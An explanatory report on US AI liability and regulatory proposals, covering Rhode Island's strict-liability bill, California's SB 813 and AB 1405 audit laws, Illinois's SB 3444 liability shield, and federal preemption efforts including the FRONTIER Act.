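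Crimes such as theft require intent, and the bill barred developers from arguing in their defence that software cannot intend anything. If a human who acted as the model did would have had the required state of mind, the court would presume that the model had it too, unless the developer could rebut the presumption.

The developer could also avoid liability by showing that the model had met the standard of care for a human doing the same job, or that it had failed at a task without doing anything that would be wrongful in a human. The developer would owe nothing, for example, if an AI system missed a tumour that a competent radiologist would also have missed.

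So the bill was less strict than its name suggests. Liability still depended on fault, but fault was judged by the model's behaviour instead of the developer's. Employers already face a similar rule. They usually have to pay when an employee carelessly injures somebody while working, however well they trained the employee.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who worked with the state's legislators, called the bill "balanced" and "innovation-friendly" in a press release from the Rhode Island General Assembly (2025). He argued that developers were taking risks with innocent people and that existing law did not always hold those developers accountable. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025), which represents more than 6,000 businesses, opposed the bill in a letter to the House Judiciary Committee.

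A Senate committee held S 358 "for further study" on 18 March 2025, according to BillTrack50. In Rhode Island, this often means a bill goes no further. Carson reintroduced the proposal as H 8052 in February 2026, and a House committee also held it for further study a month later. No later action on either bill is known.

### SB 813 and private certification

In California, Senator Jerry McNerney proposed legal protection for developers that submitted to outside checks. The 26 March 2025 version of the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025) would require the attorney general to approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. These organizations would certify AI models and applications whose developers took "heightened care" and followed best practices. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would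 be a complete defence in court, except against a claim of intentional misconduct.

Academics and civil society experts who supported the bill argued that AI changes too fast for a traditional agency to regulate. They said independent specialists could update their standards more quickly, and the legal protection would give companies a reason to seek a certificate, which the bill did not require.

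*Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the bill's April hearing, was highly critical. The committee pointed out that the defence would protect anyone who used a certified system, including a company that noticed serious safety problems in its self-driving cars and put them on the road anyway. A pedestrian's family could not have sued either the car company or the developer. Users would also have had a reason not to investigate dangers, since knowing about them might make their misconduct look intentional.

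The committee also expected a "check-the-box" approach to safety, because a certified developer would gain little by doing more than the certificate required. Certifiers would compete for customers, which might lead them to lower their standards. The attorney general could withdraw a certifier's approval if a certified model caused significant harm, but could not change the certifier's plan. Each certifier would also audit its own independence. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier.

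These objections are strong against the complete defence but weaker against certification in general, because a good certifier might find problems that a court would discover only after an accident. Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, suggested a way to keep that benefit. It wrote that courts could already consider whether a company had met a respected standard, so a useful certificate would help a careful company without any special rule, and a worthless one would not stop victims from recovering damages.

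Some industry groups opposed the bill for different reasons, even though it offered a nearly complete shield from lawsuits. The California Chamber of Commerce thought the attorney general's office lacked technical expertise and called the criteria unclear, while TechNet preferred established international standards bodies. Both objected that industry would have too small a role in the certifying organizations.

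McNerney agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Victims could have overcome this presumption with evidence to the contrary, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Victims suing for negligence already have to prove a lack of care, so this version would have protected developers much less.

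### What California signed in 2026

By July 2026, SB 813 had become a bill about standards for auditors. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) describes a proposed seven-member commission that would write minimum standards for legal compliance and stricter ones for safety. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every industry that uses AI.

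Governor Newsom signed a simpler version on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains no commission and no liability shield. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one, and an organization may accept payment from a company it assesses only if the fee does not depend on the result.

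If a developer is sued over harm, the fact that an auditor followed a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Consumer Attorneys of California had recommended a very similar rule in 2025. A court could presumably also consider the auditor's findings, so a critical report might help the victim.

On the same day, Newsom signed Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, which regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or have interests that would compromise their independence. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case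 to the attorney general.

The governor's office described the two laws as the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to Ramos's news report on the signing. For now, the laws mostly tell an agency to write standards. Illinois already requires audits but has no system for approving auditors, while California is building such a system but doesn't require frontier developers to use it. Illinois's audit requirement begins a year before California's registry has to open, so the first audits may come too early to benefit from it.

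| | SB 813 in March 2025 | SB 813 as signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the outside body | Attorney general | Government Operations Agency |
| What the outside body does | Certifies models and applications | Assesses the risks of AI systems |
| Effect in a lawsuit over harm | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | Evidence for the court to consider |
| Must developers take part? | No | No |

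### Illinois's liability shield

Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly on 4 February 2026. The bill would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", which it defined almost as New York's June 2025 bill had. A critical harm had to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage. It also had to result from either a weapon of mass destruction or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

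To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a transparency report at release. It would have lost the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness usually means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway, so a qualifying developer that was merely careless would have owed nothing.

The conditions were light. The protocol had to give only a high-level summary of subjects such as testing and security, and the company could redact it. The bill did not require the company to keep following the protocol after release, so a company that failed to monitor for misuse would not have lost the shield for that reason alone. A company with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the European Union's safety requirements or by making a testing agreement with a federal agency. In August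 2025, OpenAI had asked California to accept much the same alternatives.

The shield also, oddly, applied only to the largest disasters. If a terrorist used a model to make a nerve agent and killed 90 people, their families could still have sued the developer for negligence, but if he killed 900, the shield would have protected a careless developer that had published the required documents. These larger disasters are the ones the state most wants companies to prevent, though one could argue that only the largest claims threaten a company's survival.

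### OpenAI, Anthropic and the rival bill

OpenAI supported SB 3444. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) called this a notable shift for a company that had mostly opposed restrictive bills. A spokesperson told Wired that the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Testifying to an Illinois Senate committee that April, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer argued for consistent laws across states.

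Neither argument justifies the shield. Published protocols may reduce risk, but Illinois required them in SB 315 without excusing careless developers. The desire for uniform rules is also a poor reason to adopt a liability rule that the frontier laws in California and New York do not contain.

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez calling SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, because the bill's shield did not cover smaller disasters or reckless conduct. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on the defendant's state of mind. Under that standard, known as strict liability, victims do not have to prove even negligence, whereas SB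 3444 would have required them to prove more than negligence.

Anthropic instead supported Illinois SB 3261, which Senator Mary Edly-Allen presented to a Senate subcommittee. The bill had the same title as Representative Daniel Didech's House bill on frontier models and child safety. It required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety plan that, if successfully carried out, would "prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk", and it barred them from using or deploying a model that posed such a risk. Governor Hochul had removed a similar ban from New York's RAISE Act four months before Anthropic announced its position.

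Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly wrote in June 2026 that regulators should be able to block the release of unsafe models. SB 3261 tried to prevent a catastrophe, whereas SB 3444 limited who would pay for one. Munis also reports that SB 3261 would have made developers liable for certain serious harms to children.

SB 3444 never reached a floor vote. It missed its deadline on 22 May 2026 and returned to the Senate's Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). SB 3261 was still in committee a week earlier, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026), and is not known to have passed. Lawmakers instead passed SB 315, which both companies supported and which contains neither the shield nor the ban.

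### A $2 billion attack under each text

Suppose a man uses a frontier model to help attack the computers of several factories. He directs every step, the model writes much of the code, and the attack destroys $2 billion of machinery. The developer had published the required protocol and transparency report and followed its protocol.

The factory owners, and insurers that had paid for the damage, could sue under any of the rules. They could certainly win against the attacker, but he could not pay $2 billion, so the important question is what they would need to prove against the developer.

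| Rule | What the victims must prove | What the developer could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | The developer was careless, and this caused the damage | It was careful, or the attacker's crime was the legal cause |
| Rhode Island's bill | Negligence, because the attacker intended the harm | The same |
| SB 813 in March 2025, if the model had a certificate | Intentional misconduct | The certificate is a complete defence |
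| SB 813 in May 2025, if the model had a certificate | Negligence, with evidence that overcomes the presumption of care | It had a certificate and was careful |
| SB 813 as signed | Negligence | It was careful, and any audit may support this |
| SB 3444 | Negligence, because a human directed the attack | It was careful, or the attacker's crime was the legal cause |

The published reports would not have given the developer special protection under any of these texts. Protection under SB 813 depended on a certificate instead, and SB 3444's shield did not cover a cyberattack that a human directed. A court could still treat the reports as evidence of care, or as evidence against the developer if they showed that it knew about the danger.

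If the man instead uses the model to make a chemical weapon and contaminates the factories, SB 3444 would apply, and the victims would have to prove that the developer was reckless or had not met the bill's conditions. They might succeed if the developer's own tests had revealed the danger before release. Without such evidence, they would probably recover nothing from the developer.

The Rhode Island bill would matter if nobody had planned the attack. If an agent working for an innocent customer damaged the factories on its own, for example, the victims could recover damages without proving that the developer was careless. But the bill excluded conduct that a user could reasonably have anticipated. In a case like the Hugging Face breach, where OpenAI was both the developer and, arguably, the user, OpenAI could have escaped strict liability by arguing that it should have anticipated the attack,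 which would have been close to admitting negligence.

### Whether liability makes developers more careful

The best argument for liability is that a company takes a danger more seriously if it will have to pay for the damage. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 0.5%. It prevents an average of $25 million in damage a year, so it is worth buying. A company under strict liability has a financial reason to buy it, while one that never pays for accidents saves $20 million a year by going without.

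Under negligence, a company has reason to buy a safeguard only if it expects a court to find that a careful developer would have bought it. A judge or jury may not know that the safeguard was possible, especially if the company never developed it. Strict liability avoids this problem because the company pays for the harm however careful it was, so it benefits from looking for precautions that nobody else has thought of. This is an advantage in a field without settled standards.

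But developers do not receive all the benefits of their models either. If a model helps a university find a new antibiotic, most of the gain goes to patients. A developer that must pay for every harm but earns only a small part of the benefit may hold back a model that would do more good than harm. The Rhode Island bill limited this effect by making developers pay only when a model did something that would be wrongful if a human did it.

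Liability also works poorly against deliberate misuse, a large part of what the catastrophic-risk bills cover. The Rhode Island bill excluded such misuse from strict liability, and in a negligence case a developer can argue that the person who misused the model was responsible.

### Open-weight models

Strict liability could be especially hard on developers that release their weights. A company that sells access to its model can raise prices to cover expected claims, monitor use and cut off dangerous customers, while a company that gives the weights away has no such income and cannot recall the copies. Under the Rhode Island text, the original developer would have remained responsible for copies that others had altered with up to $1 million of fine-tuning.

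The exclusion for deliberate misuse would have removed much of this burden. If somebody stripped the safeguards from an open model to build a weapon, the original developer would not have been strictly liable. Strict liability would have applied only if an altered copy did something harmful that neither the user nor the person who altered it could have expected. Developers could still have faced negligence claims, as opponents of SB 1047 had feared. None of the proposed liability rules took effect, so the number of releases they would have prevented is unknown.

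### Damages larger than the company

A company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The average harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $5 billion, so its own average loss is only $50 million a year. Even under strict liability, it has little financial reason to spend much more than that on prevention, although doing so would be worthwhile for everyone else.

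This problem is smaller for Google than for a start-up, and most of the largest developers could probably pay the damages from the $2 billion attack. But the problem grows with the size of the disaster, so liability is weakest as a deterrent against the most harmful ones.

The usual proposed remedy is compulsory insurance. If the state required the developer in this example to carry $20 billion of cover, an insurer would have to charge at least $200 million a year to break even. The company would then pay a large premium before any accident, and could lower it by persuading the insurer that its models were safer. With its own money at stake, the insurer would have more reason to inspect the company's work closely than a certifier that could lose only its licence.

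Insurers would struggle to set prices because there is no record of AI catastrophes to base them on. They might also face claims from several customers at once if those customers used the same flawed model. If no insurer offered enough cover, the insurance requirement would amount to a ban on release. If the state set the minimum cover too low, most of the losses from a catastrophe would still be uninsured.

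Nuclear power is a partial precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, American reactor operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. In return, the law caps what they owe. SB 3444 would have protected AI developers from the largest claims without requiring insurance or creating a fund for victims. The Rhode Island bill and SB 813 did not require insurance either.

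## The federal effort to override state AI laws

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws on almost any commercial subject by passing a law of its own. From May 2025, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration repeatedly tried to use this power, or similar means, against state AI laws. By December 2026 Congress had passed no such law, and the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois still stood.

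### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large package of tax and spending measures. Its AI clause, section 43201(c) of the original version (Hung 2026), would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing nearly any law that regulated AI models or automated decisions, except laws that treat AI like other technology.

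At the time, New York's legislature was a few weeks from passing the RAISE Act, and California's SB 53 was still an early, narrow bill. The moratorium would have made both largely unenforceable until 2035, and the House bill contained no federal rules on frontier models to replace them.

Senate rules complicated the plan because H.R. 1 was a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority instead of the sixty votes that most bills need in practice, but may contain only measures that affect federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), a $42 billion federal program for places with poor internet connections. His version added $500 million to the program, and states that wanted a share would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. Opponents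 feared that the wording also put existing grants at risk. The condition would have put the most pressure on rural states, while California could more easily have done without the money.

Cruz, House Republican leaders and much of the technology industry argued that companies needed relief from state rules while Congress wrote a national standard. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans as opponents. Forty attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against the House version of the moratorium, and seventeen Republican governors signed another against the Senate version. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed the moratorium as too blunt. Opponents mainly objected that Congress would remove state protections before anyone had written the national standard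 meant to replace them.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The senators were less united than that margin suggests, because Cruz voted for removal once he knew he had lost.

### The attempts that autumn

The White House returned to the idea three weeks later in its AI Action Plan, which said that federal AI funding should not go to states with burdensome AI rules. The plan also said that the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws, but did not say how to tell prudent laws from burdensome ones.

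Representative Michael Baumgartner proposed a single national standard in H.R. 5388, the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act. Legisletter's bill tracker, *AI regulation*, also lists Cruz's SANDBOX Act, which would have let companies apply for exemptions from federal rules but not from state ones.

House Republican leaders then considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The news broke on 17 November, according to Alvarez (2025), a critical report for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. President Trump endorsed the idea on social media the next day. Congress passed the defence bill in December without preemption, but by then Trump had acted on his own.

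### What Executive Order 14365 can and cannot do

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The order says that a national framework "must forbid State laws that conflict with the policy set forth in this order", but it does not forbid those laws itself, and could not.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. It cannot repeal a state statute or excuse a company from obeying one. Under the US Constitution, a state law gives way to the Constitution itself, treaties, acts of Congress, and regulations that an agency issues under powers Congress gave it, but not to the president's policy preferences. The order instead directs officials to use their existing powers in four main ways.

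The order gave the Justice Department 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force may argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful. But judges decide these cases, and conflict with the order is not a legal ground for striking down a state law.

The order also uses federal funding to put pressure on states. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, and states on the list would lose BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, which pay for things other than building broadband networks. Congress controls federal spending, so an agency can add such a condition only if a statute allows it, and the order accordingly applies "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Agencies must also consider whether they can make other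 grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws while it receives the money.

The third method is agency action. The order directs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. This has little to do with frontier laws, which mostly regulate what a company reports about its model. The order also requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. Such a standard would directly affect SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But Congress gave the FCC authority over communications by wire and radio, and it is doubtful that this authority extends to safety testing of AI models.

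Finally, the order required White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress. The order's well-known exception for child safety limits only what they may propose in that bill, so the task force could in principle still sue over a state child-safety law.

The order names only one state law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. But it also required the Commerce Department to look for laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and disclosure is the central duty in all three frontier laws.

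### The case for one national rule

The order's main argument against state-by-state regulation is that it creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is hardest on start-ups. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave an example of conflicting state laws at a December 2026 debate that Keith reported. Some online safety laws require a company to check its users' ages, while others restrict collecting or storing the personal information it would need to do so, so the company cannot solve the problem by obeying the stricter law. Schruers also warned that states may define AI products differently, and that small businesses might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult.

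The patchwork argument is much weaker against the three frontier laws. They share their main definitions and thresholds, so a developer can usually satisfy all of them by following the strictest version. For example, a company that reports every critical safety incident within 72 hours, as New York and Illinois require, also meets California's 15-day deadline. Developers still have some extra work, such as registering and paying fees in two states, but the heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers.

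State frontier AI laws may become less similar. New York's new office can add reporting rules, Illinois has added audits, and Michigan's bill would have required public reports that no other state sought. Industry therefore has more reason to worry about future frontier laws than about the first three.

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, based on his assumption that preemption would lead companies to adopt AI faster and become more productive. If state laws slow adoption only half as much as he assumes, and the revenue falls in proportion, the estimated savings fall by about $280 billion.

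The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is almost no use for judging frontier laws, which place no duties on businesses that merely use AI. The figure also did not come from an independent body, and CCIA represents technology companies that want preemption.

Supporters of a national rule also cite competition with China, and the order describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". The largest developers had already published most of what SB 53 requires, and none is known to have delayed a model because of it. The argument would be strong if a state law delayed every new American model by six months. SB 53 also makes no exception for Chinese developers, though California would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no business in the state.

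The best reply to the demand for a national rule is that no such rule exists. If Congress removes the state laws before passing one, companies will have no standard to follow. Representative Doug Fiefia of Utah, who debated Schruers, added that states are "laboratories of democracy", whose experiments can guide Congress. Illinois, for example, will find out whether audits of frontier developers work. But one state's experiment also affects people in other states, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. A rule in Illinois may determine how the company treats customers in Texas, who cannot vote in Illinois.

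### The interstate-commerce argument

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states. Courts have long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against businesses from other states, or burden interstate trade far more than a law's local benefits justify. This rule, the dormant Commerce Clause, applies even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. The order relies on it when it says that some state AI laws regulate beyond state borders.

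The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on the sale of meat from pigs kept in very small pens. Farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat, but the Court refused to treat a state law as invalid just because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere.

SB 53 looks easier to defend than the pork law. It treats Californian developers the same as any others, and several of the largest are based in the state. A challenger would have to show that the cost of publishing a framework and reporting accidents far exceeds the value of possibly preventing a catastrophe. A court would be more receptive to a challenge if two states imposed contradictory requirements on developers, but no states have done so yet.

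The First Amendment may be a more promising ground for a challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and treat hate speech and misinformation, because the requirement probably compelled them to express opinions. A developer could argue that its views about acceptable risk are opinions too. California would answer that test results, release dates and accidents are facts about a commercial product.

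### The March framework and the June draft

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that again called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Schruers said the framework showed the urgency of advancing American leadership in AI, but warned that an overly restrictive approach could face legal challenges. The framework was a recommendation, so Congress still had to write the law.

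Some who had opposed the moratorium on its own were willing to override state laws if Congress replaced them with federal rules. Sen. Marsha Blackburn's proposal would have displaced state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. According to a summary from her office, it would also have required developers to have safety protocols, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security.

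Two House members, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, took a similar approach on 4 June when they published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a federal version of the state frontier laws, with the same $500 million revenue threshold and penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate AI model development for three years, though they could still have regulated how people use the models.

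Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call points out that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. State attorneys general would have enforced the new federal standards, but state legislatures could not have strengthened them. The draft would also have displaced AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

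IAPP's *A view from DC* called the proposed federal rules arguably stronger than the state ones, but noted that the proposal relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency the power to block releases.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He objected that the draft would turn the existing minimum into a maximum, so states could not respond to new dangers. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, also opposed federal preemption, calling it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

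On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They predicted that the technology industry would "weaponize such a provision in court", Broadband Breakfast reports. Their concern was reasonable, because the line between developing a model and using it is often unclear. For example, if a state requires a chatbot to refuse to discuss suicide methods with children, the developer may have to retrain the model, and could then argue that the rule regulates development rather than use.

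### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. One of them, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, called the danger "a four-alarm fire" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The sponsors dropped the three-year limit but confined the override to three subjects.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and defines catastrophic risk much as California does, but it changes which companies have the heavier duties. A "large" frontier developer is one that has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. This would include a well-funded start-up with few customers, which has only light duties under SB 53. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue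 and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period.

In several respects the bill is stricter than any state law:

- An official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, which state laws leave to the companies.
- Very large developers would have to hire a federally licensed auditor, who would judge whether their safeguards are adequate as well as whether they follow their own framework.
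- The theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. This would probably cover an incident like the Hugging Face breach.
- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

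The emergency power would restore, at the national level, part of a release ban that New York's governor had removed from the RAISE Act seven months earlier. It would depend on the Secretary of Commerce being willing to use it. A first emergency order would expire within 45 days, and a final order after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it. Officials could raise the bill's compute and spending thresholds but not lower them, so they could not extend the bill to a small but dangerous model.

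Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. States could still regulate people who use AI, protect minors, control their own purchases, and apply general laws that do not target AI developers. A victim could therefore still sue a developer for negligence, though the bill would protect licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

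The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The word "new" is an odd choice for that purpose, because those laws have already been enacted. A court could read "new" as either additional to the federal duties or later than the federal act. Under the second reading, the clause would not override those three laws.

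The narrowing won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, but Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) still had objections. Carson complained in an ARI statement that the override had no end date, would start immediately and might reach laws on ordinary harms to patients and consumers.

The text supports the last complaint. Section 9's part on incident reporting refers to "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without requiring that the incident be catastrophic or the model a frontier model. The section also counts any organization that trains a model for internal use as a developer. If a hospital trained a model to read X-rays, and state law required it to report each time the model injured a patient, the hospital could argue that Congress had overridden that requirement.

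ARI's concern about timing is also justified. If the bill had become law on 1 January 2027, California could have lost the power to enforce frameworks that day, while companies would have had until January 2028 to comply with the federal duty. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supported the bill, asked for state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready, according to a statement in Capitol Releases. ARI's own example is weaker. Carson said the market for federal auditors would take years to develop, but no state requires the kind of audit those licensed firms would perform.

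### Three state duties under an override and under a floor

On 19 November 2026 Trahan proposed changing section 9(b) to floor preemption, under which federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would remain in force. The federal minimum wage works this way, but AI duties are harder to compare than hourly rates. Trahan has published only a summary of her change, so the last column below is partly a prediction.

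| State duty | Full override (July text) | Floor (November proposal) |
|---|---|---|
| California: publish a frontier AI framework and follow it | Displaced | Probably displaced where the federal duty applies, but may survive for companies that only California covers |
| New York: report a critical safety incident within 72 hours | Displaced | The deadline survives if the federal one is longer |
| Illinois: hire an outside auditor every year | Displaced | Largely duplicates the federal audit, but stricter details may survive |

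Under the July text, California could no longer require a company to publish its framework, because section 9 lists such disclosures by name. The duty to follow the framework would probably be preempted too, although it governs conduct, not disclosure. If the federal law were instead a floor, its duty would look more protective than California's because it comes with minimum standards, but the two laws cover different companies. A developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $700 million on AI over three years would need a framework under California's law but not under the federal bill. A court would have to decide whether to compare the two laws as a whole or company by company.

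New York's reporting rule sets a short deadline but covers a narrow list of incidents. Under the override, companies would report to the Commerce Department instead of New York's new office, and the state's attorney general could ask for copies. Under a federal floor, New York might keep its deadline for incidents on its own list, while the broader federal list covered other incidents. A company might then have two deadlines for the same accident, a complication that preemption is supposed to remove.

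Illinois's audit requirement would lose the least in substance. The federal bill requires large developers to hire an auditor every year to check compliance with their frameworks, and it copies the Illinois rules on competence and financial interests almost word for word. The override would replace the state duty with a close federal copy. If the federal law instead set only a minimum standard, Illinois could argue that its detailed assessment of internal controls is more protective, and try to keep at least that part.

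California's rule against punishing whistleblowers would probably survive the override because it is not about transparency, auditing or incident reporting by the developer. On a plain reading, so would a state ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one in the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act. The July text might therefore prevent New York from requiring a report about a dangerous model but not from banning the model, a result the sponsors presumably did not intend. A court could still strike down such a ban if it interfered with the federal emergency powers.

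### Prospects in the new Congress

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, taking at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The roundup also cites Politico's report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Besides the floor, her new version would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors.

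A federal floor suits a Democratic House, but it may make the bill harder to enact. To get sixty votes in the Senate, Trahan would still need some Republicans, and the bill would then need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. A floor gives Republicans and the industry much less of what they wanted from a federal law, because companies would still have to watch every state legislature for stricter rules. Supporters of the state laws can wait, since those laws remain in force if Congress does nothing.

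At the December debate, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, suggested reducing the conflict by having Congress match the strongest state protections in its own law and leave courts to settle any direct contradictions. States would then have less reason to add rules. Companies would get more uniformity, but at the strictest level, which many of them oppose.

### The lawsuits so far

The main court case concerned a law on discrimination, not catastrophic risk. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies to guard against discrimination when they used AI for important decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, but Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled. Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May 2026. It relies mainly on notices to the people affected, and EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

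The federal government therefore got much of what it wanted without a ruling on its legal arguments. But the lawsuits were not the only cause. Colorado had postponed the original law in August 2025, before the executive order, and Polis had expressed doubts about it when he signed it in 2024.

On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to ask for comments on the policy statement that Trump's order had called for. In the draft, the commission argued that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" if it conflicts with federal regulation. Colorado had replaced that law almost seven weeks earlier. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal in late November. Even a final version would mainly explain how the commission reads an existing statute, and courts could disagree.

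No known lawsuit challenges SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. One likely reason is that New York's law and most of Illinois's law do not take effect until 2027 or later. Another is that the companies with the most obvious right to sue have little reason to. Anthropic supported SB 53 and SB 315, OpenAI testified for SB 315, and a developer that sued over a duty to disclose its safety practices would draw attention to those practices. The Justice Department could sue on its own, but it would need a better argument than that state laws differ.

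### Did federal pressure slow the states?

Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Governors signed nearly all of those laws before the December order, many of them while Congress was debating the moratorium or soon afterwards, so the threat of a ten-year ban did not stop states from legislating. The 131 laws provide a baseline for judging the order, but measuring a slowdown would require a 2026 total compiled by the same method. Even that comparison might mislead, because most state AI bills place no duties on companies, and their number could fall for reasons unrelated to federal action.

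Individual governors' decisions are more informative. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. Illinois enacted its audit law in July 2026, and California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing that September. Governor Ned Lamont of Connecticut signed SB 5, a broad AI law, even though CCIA had asked him to veto it, arguing that it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment". All four governors are Democrats, and their voters were unlikely to punish them for defying Trump.

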